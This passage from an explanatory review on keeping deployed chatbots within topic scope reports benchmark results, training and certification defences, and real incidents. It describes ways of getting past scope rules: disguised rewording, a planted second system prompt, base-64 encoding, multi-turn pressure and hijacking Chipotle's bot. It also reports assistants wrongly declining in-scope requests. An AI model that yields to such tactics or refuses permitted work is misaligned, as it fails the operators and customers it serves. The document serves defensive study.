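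Disguising an out-of-scope question as one within scope also makes the answer more likely to be wrong. Five open models answered the original MMLU questions correctly 81% to 85% of the time, but only 67% to 71% of the time after the questions were reworded for BankHelper.

Lei and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese and Hindi. All twelve open models declined more disguised requests in Hindi than in English, perhaps because translation weakened disguises written in English. Some models also declined more in-scope questions. Mistral Small declined 97% of disguised requests in Hindi but answered only 49% of in-scope questions. Qwen3 235B declined 62% of disguised requests in Hindi, up from 29% in English, and still answered 98% of in-scope questions. For direct requests, results could be worse in Hindi than in English. Gemma 3 27B declined 63% of them in Hindi and 94% in English.

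### Results that fit the theory badly

Most models in the table declined far fewer disguised requests than direct ones. This agrees with the prediction that violations become more common as out-of-scope requests get closer to allowed ones. For the medical scheduling assistant, plots of the requests' vectors also show that rewording moved the requests towards the in-scope questions.

Claude 3.5 Haiku did the opposite, declining 7.90% of direct requests and 77.96% of disguised ones. Phi-4-mini also declined disguised requests more often than direct ones, at 41% versus 35% in English and 98% versus 55% in Hindi. The theory treats rejection as recognizing what is foreign, but an assistant must also act on that recognition. Developers train chat models to be helpful, so a model may answer a short exam question that it recognizes as out of scope, because the question is harmless and easy. A long,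 contrived request might instead trigger the system prompt's warning against attempts to get around the rules. Lei and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its reply, also had inconsistent effects. The benchmark includes seven sizes of Qwen3 with and without it:

| Qwen3 size | Direct declined: without reasoning | Direct declined: with | Disguised declined: without | Disguised declined: with |
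|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 96.52% | 37.91% | 17.49% | 3.92% |
| 30B | 81.89% | 99.52% | 23.95% | 93.10% |
| 14B | 98.64% | 60.54% | 16.35% | 5.40% |
| 8B | 98.96% | 47.69% | 45.95% | 5.91% |
| 4B | 59.57% | 92.14% | 9.10% | 49.07% |
| 1.7B | 18.53% | 2.98% | 0.95% | 0.89% |
| 0.6B | 36.69% | 9.94% | 2.20% | 3.35% |

Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify accepting a request. That could explain why the combined score fell for five sizes, but not why the 30B and 4B models improved greatly. For each of those two sizes, the paper lists two separately released models, one for reasoning and one for direct answers. For each of the other five, it lists a single model, presumably with reasoning switched on or off. The difference in training may therefore matter more than the reasoning itself.

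Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, also found uneven gains from reasoning models by OpenAI and DeepSeek. They built their tests from real system prompts and report that models often overlook relevant restrictions.

A model's size does not reliably predict how well it keeps to its scope either. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B declined 46% of disguised requests and the 235B model declined 29%, but the 8B model also answered fewer in-scope questions (88% against 99%).

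### Which parts of the prompt help

An appendix to the benchmark shows how five open models behaved as Lei and colleagues built up the system prompt one section at a time. The published prompts have eight sections. Assuming that the experiment added them in their published order, these are the results for two of the models:

| Prompt up to and including | Llama 3.3 70B: in-scope answered | Llama: direct declined | Mistral Small: in-scope answered | Mistral: disguised declined |
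|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 99.5% | 18.4% | 90.6% | 6.8% |
| Role | 99.3% | 20.2% | 85.8% | 18.9% |
| Allowed behaviour | 99.3% | 19.6% | 87.0% | 22.7% |
| Forbidden behaviour | 99.1% | 32.6% | 87.5% | 31.3% |
| Defences | 97.9% | 73.5% | 82.4% | 72.5% |
| Fallback reply | 97.1% | 84.6% | 78.0% | 83.9% |
| Examples | 97.5% | 80.7% | 71.8% | 75.1% |
| Summary | 96.3% | 70.7% | 71.7% | 76.6% |

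The list of allowed behaviour made almost no difference to Llama, but the section on defences more than doubled its refusals of direct requests. In BankHelper's prompt, that section tells the assistant to stay strictly within its scope and to discard off-topic requests that arrive bundled with banking questions. Adding it also improved Phi-4 and Qwen3 30B by more than 20 points on direct requests.

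The last two sections did not help consistently. Four of the five models refused fewer disguised requests with the full prompt than with the prompt that stopped at the fallback reply. The experiment always added sections in the same order, so it cannot show what the defences would do on their own or whether the examples would help a shorter prompt.

Lei and colleagues conclude that longer prompts have little effect on how often models accept in-scope questions. Their table shows that this is true for Llama but not for Mistral Small, whose acceptance rate fell by 19 percentage points.

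### Telling a shifted threshold from better discrimination

A stricter prompt can raise refusals by making the model more reluctant to answer anything, which moves it along the same risk-coverage curve, or by helping it tell in-scope requests from the others. The acceptance rate for in-scope requests and the refusal rate for out-of-scope requests together give a simple check. If an assistant declines requests at random, the two rates add up to 100%, however often it declines. A sum well above 100% means that the assistant can tell the two kinds of request apart. If a stricter prompt raises both rates, greater reluctance cannot be the explanation.

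Lei and colleagues tested two reminders appended to the user's message. One tells the model to return to the system prompt, and the other asks it to reduce the request to its shortest equivalent. Both also make the model first state whether it will respond. The results therefore combine the effect of a reminder with the effect of a forced decision, and no experiment in the paper separates them.

The system-prompt reminder had these effects in English:

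| Model | In-scope answered: before | After | Direct declined: before | After | Disguised declined: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.71% | 37.14% | 94.22% | 97.42% | 18.21% | 69.30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.62% | 98.29% | 69.73% | 98.40% | 4.21% | 85.43% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.14% | 79.65% | 99.91% | 99.99% | 76.44% | 99.27% |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.14% | 84.38% | 83.74% | 98.78% | 27.75% | 80.03% |
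| Qwen3 30B | 84.57% | 86.19% | 81.89% | 99.77% | 23.95% | 96.80% |

Gemma mostly became stricter after the reminder. It refused more disguised requests, but it also refused more than 60% of in-scope requests, and its combined score fell from about 64 to 51. Its acceptance rate for in-scope requests and its refusal rate for disguised ones added up to 92% before the reminder, slightly worse than the 100% expected from random refusal, and 106% afterwards.

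Llama's sum rose from 104% to 184%, while its acceptance fell by only 1.3 points. A shifted threshold could in principle produce this result too, if the model already ranked nearly all the disguised requests, and very few in-scope questions, just below its old threshold. In that case, Llama could already distinguish the requests, but its threshold was in the wrong place. The reminder helps an operator under either explanation.

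Mistral Small and Qwen3 30B show the clearest evidence of better discrimination because they improved on all three measures. The prediction that more refusals reduce acceptance therefore does not apply to them.

The same reminder can have a different effect in another language. In Chinese it cut Mistral Small's acceptance rate from 75% to 30%, and in Hindi from 67% to 19%. Llama still answered more than 90% of in-scope questions in both languages and declined at least 90% of disguised requests. Among the closed models, GPT-5 refused 73% of disguised requests, up from 63%, with almost no drop in its acceptance rate, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance rate fell from 97% to 57%.

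Asking for a shorter version of the request worked less well for Llama, which then declined 37% of disguised requests. It made Gemma more likely to answer, so Gemma answered 93% of in-scope questions instead of 74%, but declined only 64% of direct requests instead of 94%.

Lei and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples, half in scope and half out of scope, from ten invented assistants. Both models then answered more in-scope questions, but the share of direct requests they declined fell from 94% to 54% for Gemma 3 27B and from 60% to 3% for Qwen3 4B. Another method, activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the output of one of the model's layers. It raised the combined score by 3 to 17 points in six small tests, but the best layer and strength differed between models and assistants, so an operator would have to search for them each time.

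### When the user's instructions conflict with the operator's

Researchers also study how models follow system prompts in general. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following an instruction from respecting the instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instruction prevails when two conflict. A model could understand a scope rule and still obey a customer who asks it to ignore the rule.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on such conflicts. Some tended to follow the system prompt and others the user, while the rest were unaffected by where an instruction came from. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but a linear classifier could predict from its activations which instruction it would follow. Changing those activations raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to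 53% on four kinds of conflict.

These tests use rules about format, wording and style, which a program can check. Scope rules add a step. A request for a mortgage quote does not openly contradict the bank's prompt, so the model must first recognize that the rule excludes it. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes an experiment that separates failures to identify the relevant instructions from failures to resolve a conflict or carry out the decision. An assistant that answers a disguised request has probably failed to identify the relevant instruction, while one that answers a plain request for a poem may be failing at a later step. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model that does well on instruction-hierarchy tests will also keep to its scope.

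### The effect of earlier turns

The benchmark's main results come from single messages, but a real chat has earlier turns. Lei and colleagues ran a two-turn test on their human-resources assistant. They began with a disguised request that the model was likely to accept, and then sent another out-of-scope request:

| Model | Direct declined: alone | After a violation | Disguised declined: alone | After a violation |
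|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.60% | 52.99% | 68.92% | 2.79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.66% | 99.06% | 74.16% | 23.28% |
| Phi-4 15B | 87.55% | 58.67% | 66.69% | 8.28% |
| Qwen3 30B | 99.90% | 80.64% | 94.89% | 69.54% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 99.86% | 99.27% | 92.92% | 29.17% |

All five models declined far fewer disguised requests after one violation, and three of them (Llama, Phi-4 and Qwen3) also declined markedly fewer direct ones. The size of the drop may not carry over to other assistants, because this one was unusually strict to begin with. When disguised requests came alone, Llama declined 69% of them with this assistant, but an average of 4% across all 21 assistants. The test also didn't include a harmless first turn for comparison, so part of the drop might come from having any earlier exchange.

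A separate test on BankHelper placed out-of-scope requests after a varying number of in-scope questions. Most models became somewhat less likely to decline as the number of earlier questions grew. Gemma became much more vulnerable to disguised requests, while Qwen3 still declined about 99% of direct ones.

In *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) gave six models company rules in a system prompt. The rules covered many kinds of behaviour as well as topics. For most models, a forbidden question led to a clear violation about as often after two to four permitted questions as it did alone. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate of clear violations rose from 3.9% to 7.9%.

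Conversations planned to gradually get a model to break its rules were much more effective, succeeding against 25% to 84% of the rules, depending on the model. Varshney and colleagues counted a rule as broken if any of five strategies worked, each with up to seven turns. If the strategies succeeded independently and equally often, each conversation would have succeeded about 6% of the time at the low end and 31% at the high end. A bank therefore has more reason to worry about the few customers who keep trying to break the rules than about those who chat for a while before asking about mortgages.

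Assistants can also stop following a rule without any pressure. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4, told never to recommend a product above $50, suggested $349 headphones eight turns later. In *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit as conflicting style requests accumulated, and returned to the limit after a reminder. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews a possible cause, which is that the system prompt makes up a smaller part of the text as a conversation grows and may have less influence on the next reply. If so, an operator could repeat the scope rule at intervals, though neither experiment tested limits on topics.

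### Forbidden topics close to the allowed ones

Most plain questions in OffTopicEval are far from the assistant's work. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests questions closer to it, using assistants for eight simulated companies with system prompts that list allowed and prohibited topics. A car maker's assistant may describe the company's own cars but not mention competitors, and a financial company's assistant may explain the company's products but not recommend investments.

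The seven models in the main comparison correctly handled 97.5% to 99.8% of plain allowed requests, but only 13% to 40% of plain prohibited requests and 3% to 20% of disguised ones. GPT-5 scored lowest on plain prohibited requests, at 13%, although it declined 98% of direct requests in OffTopicEval.

Nearness probably explains part of that gap, but the two tests differ in other ways. Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and counted a response as correct only if it explicitly refused. But their sample system prompt tells the assistant to redirect customers politely, so a reply that ignored a question about a rival's car and described the company's own might follow the prompt and still count as a failure.

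Scoring may also explain the contrast with the results of Varshney and colleagues, who reported violations in fewer than 4% of replies to single forbidden requests. They counted a reply as a violation only if it received the most severe of five grades. Also counting the second most severe grade raised the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 3.9% to 12.4%.

The scoring rule is unlikely to account for all the failures in *Compass*. A revised prompt instructed the assistant to refuse at once and refer the customer to a phone line, without further explanation. Scores barely changed, with Claude Sonnet 4 going from 22% to 23% and GPT-5 from 13% to 12%. They should have risen considerably if polite redirection had caused most of the low scores. Choi and colleagues also found that in more than 60% of closed models' failures on disguised requests, the reply began with a refusal and then supplied the forbidden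 content.

Adding eight worked examples to the prompt helped some models. With the examples, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 34% of disguised requests, up from 20%, but accepted 87% of allowed requests that resemble forbidden ones, down from 93%. The sum of the two rates rose from 113% to 121%, so the examples made the model slightly better at telling the two kinds of request apart, as well as stricter.

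A gate in front of the same model raised the refusal rate for plain prohibited requests to 97% and still let through 93% of plain allowed ones. On the hard cases, it declined 61% of disguised requests and answered only 37% of the allowed requests that looked suspicious. Those two rates add up to 98%, which is no better than the 100% expected from refusing requests at random. An operator who tested the gate only on plain requests would miss this failure.

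### Newer models and requests that are partly allowed

In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though later models have already superseded these too. They gave nine models the rules of 30 invented companies and asked questions to which two or more rules applied. At the bank, a customer might ask, "How do I replace my lost card, and what would a 20-year mortgage cost me?" The assistant should explain how to replace the card and decline to quote a mortgage.

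Every test question came with a list of what the reply must include and what it must leave out. This avoids the scoring problem in *Compass*, because a partial answer can count as correct, and a complete refusal counts as an error if part of the question was allowed.

The five models tested with only one applicable rule made errors in 2.4% to 4.2% of replies, while the nine tested with several applicable rules made errors in 16% to 49%. On questions with both an allowed and a restricted part, the error rate was 13% for GPT-5.5, 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Longer questions were not much harder than shorter ones, so length does not explain the difference.

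The test questions are designed to target weak points. When Liu and colleagues had a model write questions from the rules alone, two of the models they tested made errors on only 4% of them, compared with 32% of the full method's questions. On the other hand, the automatic judge missed 30% of the errors that people found and rarely raised false alarms, so the true error rates on these questions are probably higher than reported.

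In a sample of 1,000 labelled cases from deployed chatbots, 48% involved more than one rule, and these were about three times as likely to produce an error. Liu and colleagues also put 90 questions involving several rules to the public chatbots of three American cities and judged 44 of the replies wrong. They designed the questions to be difficult, so residents with everyday questions probably see far fewer errors.

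## Experiments with scope training and output checks

Yunis and colleagues used several methods to train models to decline out-of-scope requests, and measured how often the models declined kinds of request missing from the training data. An operator can also check each answer after the model writes it, and one such check comes with a mathematical guarantee.

### Six ways to restrict a model

Yunis and colleagues took their prompts from public collections of language tasks and grouped them into ten categories, such as sentiment analysis, summarization, story composition and program execution (working out the result of a described function). In each experiment they allowed some categories, refused others and left the rest out of training. They trained on 2,048 allowed and 2,048 refused prompts, divided equally among the categories on each side, then tested the model on 256 new prompts from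 every category. They used Mistral 7B, Granite 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but ran most of the detailed experiments on Mistral alone.

They compared six methods:

- Prompting uses only the two-sentence scope rule quoted earlier. The other five methods use the same prompt and add something to it.
- Supervised fine-tuning, as described earlier, trains the model on proper answers and stock refusals.
- Preference training, by a method called direct preference optimization, uses both kinds of reply for every prompt. It makes the right reply more probable relative to the wrong one.
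- A probe is a small network that reads the internal vectors from all layers of the unchanged model and accepts or rejects the request. It is a gate, like the filters that screen requests.
- Circuit breakers disrupt the model's internal processing of refused requests.
- The last method applies fine-tuning first and circuit breakers second.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced circuit breakers to interrupt harmful output. Let v be the vector that the original model computes at some layer, and v′ the vector after training. For an allowed prompt, the training penalty is the squared distance between v and v′, so the model's processing stays almost the same. For a refused prompt, the penalty is

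max(0, cos(v, v′)),

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training pushes v′ away from the original direction until the model can no longer write a normal reply.

Circuit breakers usually don't produce a polite refusal. Yunis and colleagues describe a sentiment-analysis assistant asked for a letter to the user's younger self. The model wrote the letter when it had only the prompt, but with circuit breakers it repeated "words" and "TV" over and over. The researchers counted this as a refusal, but a bank would have to detect the garbled text and replace it with a proper message before the customer saw it.

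### Refusing categories that were not in training

The paper prints exact figures for two experiments with Mistral 7B. In one, the researchers allowed six categories of classification and writing, and refused program execution and maths word problems. In the other, they swapped the two sides. Both experiments left the same two categories out of training: question answering and a set of general requests, such as for a lunch recipe. All five trained methods refused at least 95% of requests from the categories they had trained on. The unseen categories were much harder:

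| Method | Two refused categories: allowed requests refused | Two refused categories: unseen requests refused | Six refused categories: allowed requests refused | Six refused categories: unseen requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
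| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |

With only two refused categories, the fine-tuned model refused fewer unseen requests and fewer allowed requests than the model that had only the prompt. Its acceptance rate for allowed requests and its refusal rate for unseen ones add up to 127%, compared with 132% for prompting, so it was more willing to answer but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. An operator who tested it only on maths and programming would have seen a 95% refusal rate and missed this.

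Every trained method refused more unseen requests with six refused categories than with two. The comparison is imperfect because the allowed categories changed as well. However, prompting did worse in the second experiment, so that experiment was not simply easier. The results also varied widely, with a reported spread of 25 percentage points around the 52% average for fine-tuning.

Circuit breakers and the probe were best at refusing unseen requests, but they leave the model's answers to allowed requests unchanged. Circuit breakers had nearly the same false refusal rates as prompting, 10% and 16%. Fine-tuning removed almost all false refusals and raised the quality score for allowed answers from 0.25 to 0.46 in the first experiment. Part of that gain may come from learning the style of the reference answers, because for most of these tasks the score measures how many words an answer shares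 with the reference.

### How the variety of refused examples changes the result

A cleaner experiment kept sentiment analysis as the only allowed category and increased the number of refused categories from one to four. The total stayed at 2,048 refused prompts, so four categories supplied 512 each. Any improvement therefore had to come from more varied refusals, not more examples.

When the refused examples had little variety, circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning became much stronger with more categories. The probe did well throughout but sometimes rejected allowed requests. The fine-tuning results agree with the prediction that how well a model rejects unseen topics depends on the variety of the refused examples. In another experiment, which varied the number of examples, many methods already worked well with 128. A bank that plans to fine-tune its assistant should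 therefore collect different kinds of stray request rather than thousands more mortgage questions.

Circuit breakers fit the prediction less well. When the allowed category was summarization or program execution, they performed worse as the refused examples became more varied. Yunis and colleagues suggest that it is hard for training to push many different kinds of vector away from their original directions at once. If so, the extra variety still carries useful information about what to refuse, but this method fails to use it.

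The paper's figures also include an exception to the rule that fine-tuning works better when variety is high. With six refused categories, circuit breakers refused 96% of unseen requests and fine-tuning refused 52%. Fine-tuning did better only on answer quality and the rate of false refusals. The better method may depend on which categories are allowed, so an operator would have to test both on kinds of request held back from training.

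Circuit breakers are also hard to tune. Their performance changed sharply with small differences in the number of training steps, and the best layers to disrupt varied between models. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe unless the refused examples have little variety. The probe did poorly on the smallest models they tested, so it needs a large enough model.

*Steering to Say No* (2026) found fine-tuning unreliable for restricting vision-language models to particular subjects with a small training set of 200 examples. In 41 of 48 settings, models refused more out-of-scope questions with the paper's own method, a form of activation steering, than with fine-tuning. The fine-tuning result differs from the good results with 128 examples, perhaps because questions on two academic subjects resemble each other more than a film review resembles a programming task.

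### Narrow scopes and persistent users

The categories in these experiments are kinds of task, while a bank wants to separate topics within one kind of task, answering questions. Yunis and colleagues came closer to this in a further test that allowed one summarization task and refused all other summarization. All the trained methods worked well when the refused training examples included other summarization tasks. Without those examples, only the probe, circuit breakers and the combined method did. The refused tasks came from different datasets than the allowed one, so the models may have relied partly on differences in style.

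Training only on near examples carried the opposite risk, that the model would fail to refuse requests far from its task. When other summarization tasks were the only refused examples, circuit breakers did very badly on requests from different categories, while preference training did quite well. When sentiment analysis replaced summarization, circuit breakers were among the best methods in the same test. A bank that trains its assistant to refuse only requests about mortgages and loans therefore cannot assume that it will also refuse requests for poems.

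Yunis and colleagues also attacked the trained Mistral models. They planted a second system prompt in the user's message, put an allowed exchange before the forbidden request, and had another model rewrite requests repeatedly until one succeeded. Prompting and fine-tuning held up poorly. The probe and the methods with circuit breakers did better, but none was close to perfect. Comparing internal vectors before and after training suggests why. Fine-tuning and preference training mainly changed the vectors at the end of a request, whereas circuit breakers changed them throughout, which may leave an attacker fewer ways around the training.

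Requests encoded in base-64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, got past every method. Most replies were invalid code or a stock phrase such as "Hello world!", so a user would have gained little from them.

### Checking the answer with a guide model

These tests cover only the attacks that researchers thought of. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove a limit that holds for every possible prompt. Their method, VALID, ignores the request and checks the draft answer with a guide, a small language model trained from scratch only on in-domain text. For the bank, that text would be answers to card questions.

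Let L(y | x) be the probability that the main model writes the text y after prompt x, and G(y) the probability of the same text according to the guide, which never sees the prompt. Each is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens (words or fragments of words). The operator chooses a threshold k and a maximum number of drafts T. The system then works as follows:

1. The main model drafts an answer y, which has N tokens.
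2. The system computes L(y | x) and G(y).
3. It returns the answer if log₂[L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN.
4. Otherwise it discards the draft and goes back to the first step.
5. After T rejected drafts, it returns "Abstained".

If M(y | x) is the probability that the whole system returns y, then for every prompt x

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The system can return y in a given round only if the main model drafts it, which has probability L(y | x), and the draft passes the test. The draft passes only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), so each round adds at most that much to the probability of returning y. There are at most T rounds, so the total probability is at most T·2^(kN)·G(y). The prompt x does not appear in this bound, so no choice of prompt can raise it.

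Suppose the bank sets k = 2 and T = 1, and the main model drafts two answers of ten tokens each. The probabilities per token are the ones that Emde and colleagues use as an illustration:

| | Answer about a card fee | Mortgage quote |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guide's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| log₂ of the ratio for ten tokens | 10 | 33.2 |
| Threshold kN | 20 | 20 |
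| Decision | Return | Reject |
| Limit on the probability under any prompt | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

The main model assigns both answers the same probability, so only the guide's probabilities distinguish them. A user might try to force the quote with a prompt such as "Repeat after me", followed by the quote. This could raise the main model's probability to 0.9 per token, but it would also raise the log ratio to 65, even farther above the threshold. To get the quote accepted, the user would need a prompt that lowers the probability to 0.04 per token or less. The main model would then write this exact quote at most about once in 10¹⁴ attempts, which is the limit in the table.

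### The cost in rejected answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computing news, and medical questions. For the medical test, the main model was Llama 3 8B. They trained a 184-million-parameter guide on about 200,000 medical question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA. The forbidden texts were answers about non-medical subjects such as geography.

Used as an ordinary detector, with the threshold that best separated the two kinds of text, the test rejected 99% of the forbidden answers and only 1% of the medical ones. A strong guarantee needs a lower k, which rejects more medical answers. To limit the probability of every forbidden text in the test set to 10⁻⁵, the system had to reject 15% of in-domain answers. At that rate, the bank's assistant would withhold 1,425 of its answers to 9,500 card questions.

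The guarantee also lowered the model's score on the PubMedQA exam, where an answer counted only if it was both correct and accepted. The score was 73.4% without a guarantee, 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

These limits sound stricter than they are, because any particular long text is improbable. In the example above, the unprotected model had only a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of writing the mortgage quote word for word. Emde and colleagues therefore divide the main model's own probability for a text, after an ordinary prompt, by VALID's limit for that text. A ratio above 1 means that the limit is lower than the model's ordinary probability. For forbidden answers that the model itself had written, the ratios were:

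| Medical answers wrongly rejected | Ratio for the median forbidden answer | Ratio that 90% of forbidden answers exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹⁸ |
| 5% | 10¹⁸ | 10⁻⁴² |
| 10% | 10³³ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 20% | 10⁵⁰ | 10³ |

With 1% false rejections, the certificate added little, because its limit on the probability of a typical forbidden answer was higher than the probability that the unprotected model would write it. For the limit to restrict nine in ten forbidden answers, the operator had to accept about 20% false rejections. These comparisons somewhat understate the certificate's benefit, because an attacker's prompt could make a forbidden answer far more probable in the unprotected model.

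Allowing up to five drafts (T = 5) cut false rejections by about half. It also raised the limit fivefold, but the limit is so small that this hardly matters. If each draft had an independent 15% chance of rejection, all five would be rejected less than 0.01% of the time. The actual improvement was much smaller, which suggests that the guide rejects almost any answer to certain questions.

### What the certificate leaves open

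The limit applies to one exact text, but a mortgage quote can take many forms. If a quote has ten places where any of four wordings would do, it has 4¹⁰ versions, or about a million. A limit of 10⁻⁹ on each version allows a total probability of about one in a thousand.

The number of versions of a forbidden text affects how an operator should choose the limit. Emde and colleagues consider a service that gets ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, and they suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹. That is right for a single text, but for a million versions of it, the same certificate would permit more than 300,000 forbidden answers a year. The true number could be far lower, but the certificate does not guarantee it. They acknowledge that nobody can add up the limits over all forbidden texts, so they report the highest limit in a sample. Forbidden answers outside the sample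 may have higher limits.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes a method that explores the tree of possible replies to a single prompt and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the reply satisfies a given property. VALID instead covers all prompts that could lead to a given reply. BEAVER's tests concerned safety. To apply the method to scope, an operator would need a property that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains a mortgage quote.

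VALID can also pass an answer that looks in-domain but responds to an out-of-domain question. "That would come to £900 a month" is in scope if the question was about card repayments, but not if it was about a mortgage. The guide scores the answer without the question, so it gives the same score in both cases. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that answers "Once a year" when asked how often to shower. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer. A reply that begins "A 20-year mortgage would cost" would be much easier for the guide to reject.

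The certificate also does not cover accuracy. A small guide may assign nearly the same probability to a correct card fee and a wrong one. Emde and colleagues also describe an attack in which the user tells the model to begin its answer with a string to which the guide assigns a high probability. This could help a forbidden answer pass the test, although the limit for the complete text would still hold.

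### A guide that has seen forbidden text

VALID's guide can be trained without forbidden examples, but its allowed examples must cover the whole scope. Emde and colleagues tested the medical system on medical questions from MMLU, the exam collection also used in OffTopicEval. The guide had not trained on questions in that style, and the system rejected many correct answers. It scored 37.1% even with a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. A looser threshold raised the score to 65%. Similarly, a bank's system might withhold good answers about card payments if its guide had trained only on answers about lost cards and fees.

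In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) address this weakness by building the guide from a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 1B. Such a guide handles far more language than one trained from scratch on a narrow subject, but it also assigns quite high probability to text about mortgages or geography, which would make the limits useless. They therefore train it further on 20,000 medical answers and about 20,000 answers on other subjects. One version of this training raises the probability of the medical answers and lowers that of the others. Another turns the guide into a classifier that gives each answer a score.

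Zhang and colleagues report that these two versions reject out-of-domain answers better than VALID and give tighter limits. The formula still holds for the classifier, because the proof works with any positive number in place of G(y). However, unlike a probability, a classifier's score does not automatically shrink as a text gets longer, so the strength of the limit depends on how the operator scales the score.

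Using a pretrained guide also means that the refused examples again need to be varied. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from three sources, including real conversations with ChatGPT, to vary their topic and style. If a subject is missing from all three, the guide may still give answers on it the high probability it learned in pretraining. The certificate would remain valid, but the limit for those answers could be too high to be useful.

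### Learning a boundary or limiting what passes

Fine-tuning, preference training, probes and circuit breakers all learn from examples of both allowed and refused requests. They are therefore subject to open-space risk when a request is unlike any of those examples, which would explain why the fine-tuned model refused so few requests from new categories.

VALID limits the accepted region directly. The guide's probabilities for all possible texts add up to 1, so no more than a million texts can have a probability above one in a million. If the guide assigns most of that probability to card answers, little remains for everything else, including subjects nobody at the bank has thought of. This is consistent with the theorems on learning from in-scope examples alone, because VALID does not guarantee that the guide will assign every forbidden text a low probability. A mortgage quote made up of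 phrases that are common in card answers could still get a high probability.

The two approaches also fail on different requests. A disguised request can get past a model trained to recognize forbidden requests, but the guide can still reject the answer if it contains an explicit mortgage quote. A short answer that doesn't state its subject can pass the guide, although a trained model might have declined the request. None of these papers compares VALID with scope training on the same data, so their results cannot show which would prevent more violations at the same rate of false refusals.

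Before launch, a bank probably has many written answers to card questions but few examples of out-of-scope requests, which suits VALID better than fine-tuning. To use VALID, the bank needs access to the main model's token probabilities, and customers must wait until the system has checked the complete answer.

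## What failures in deployed assistants show

A topic limit could have prevented only some chatbot failures, though news reports tend to treat them all as the same kind of failure. The table sorts nine failures by type of error. The reports do not include the operators' scope rules, so the sorting relies on each assistant's apparent purpose.

| Assistant | Request | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet dealership, 2023 | A poem and a Python script | Far out-of-scope request answered |
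| Chevrolet dealership, 2023 | Car advice that ended with a Tesla | Near out-of-scope request answered |
| Chevrolet dealership, 2023 | A new Chevrolet for $1 | In-scope request answered wrongly |
| Air Canada, 2022 | How to claim a bereavement fare | In-scope request answered wrongly |
| DPD (parcel delivery), 2024 | A poem about how bad DPD is | Far out-of-scope request answered |
| Virgin Money, 2025 | Whether two savings accounts can be merged | In-scope request declined |
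| Amazon's Rufus, 2026 | A formula for robot sensors | Far out-of-scope request answered |
| Chipotle's Pepper, 2026 | Python code | Far out-of-scope request answered |
| America.gov, 2026 | A new version of a poem from a video game | Far out-of-scope request answered |

### Answers that had nothing to do with the business

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, got its ChatGPT-based assistant to write a poem and a Python script, price a car at a dollar and recommend buying a Tesla, according to *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (Horwitz, 2023). Horwitz runs Fullpath, the company that supplied the assistant.

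A gate that recognizes requests far out of scope could have stopped the poem and the script. The Tesla recommendation would have been harder to prevent, because it came from a question about cars. The dollar offer was in scope, because selling Chevrolets was the assistant's job. According to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* entry, the user had first manipulated the assistant into agreeing with any statement. The assistant called the offer legally binding, but Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* points out that it was not.

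In March 2026, developers noticed that Pepper, the ordering assistant of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would write Python code. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, one developer worked out how Pepper's chat window communicates with its server, and another used this to connect Pepper to a coding program. Chipotle then changed the system to block such connections.

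Two accounts of the cost differ, and neither gives a figure. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) argues that Chipotle risked spending significant sums on computing, while a law professor told Gizmodo that the activity did not meaningfully affect the company's costs.

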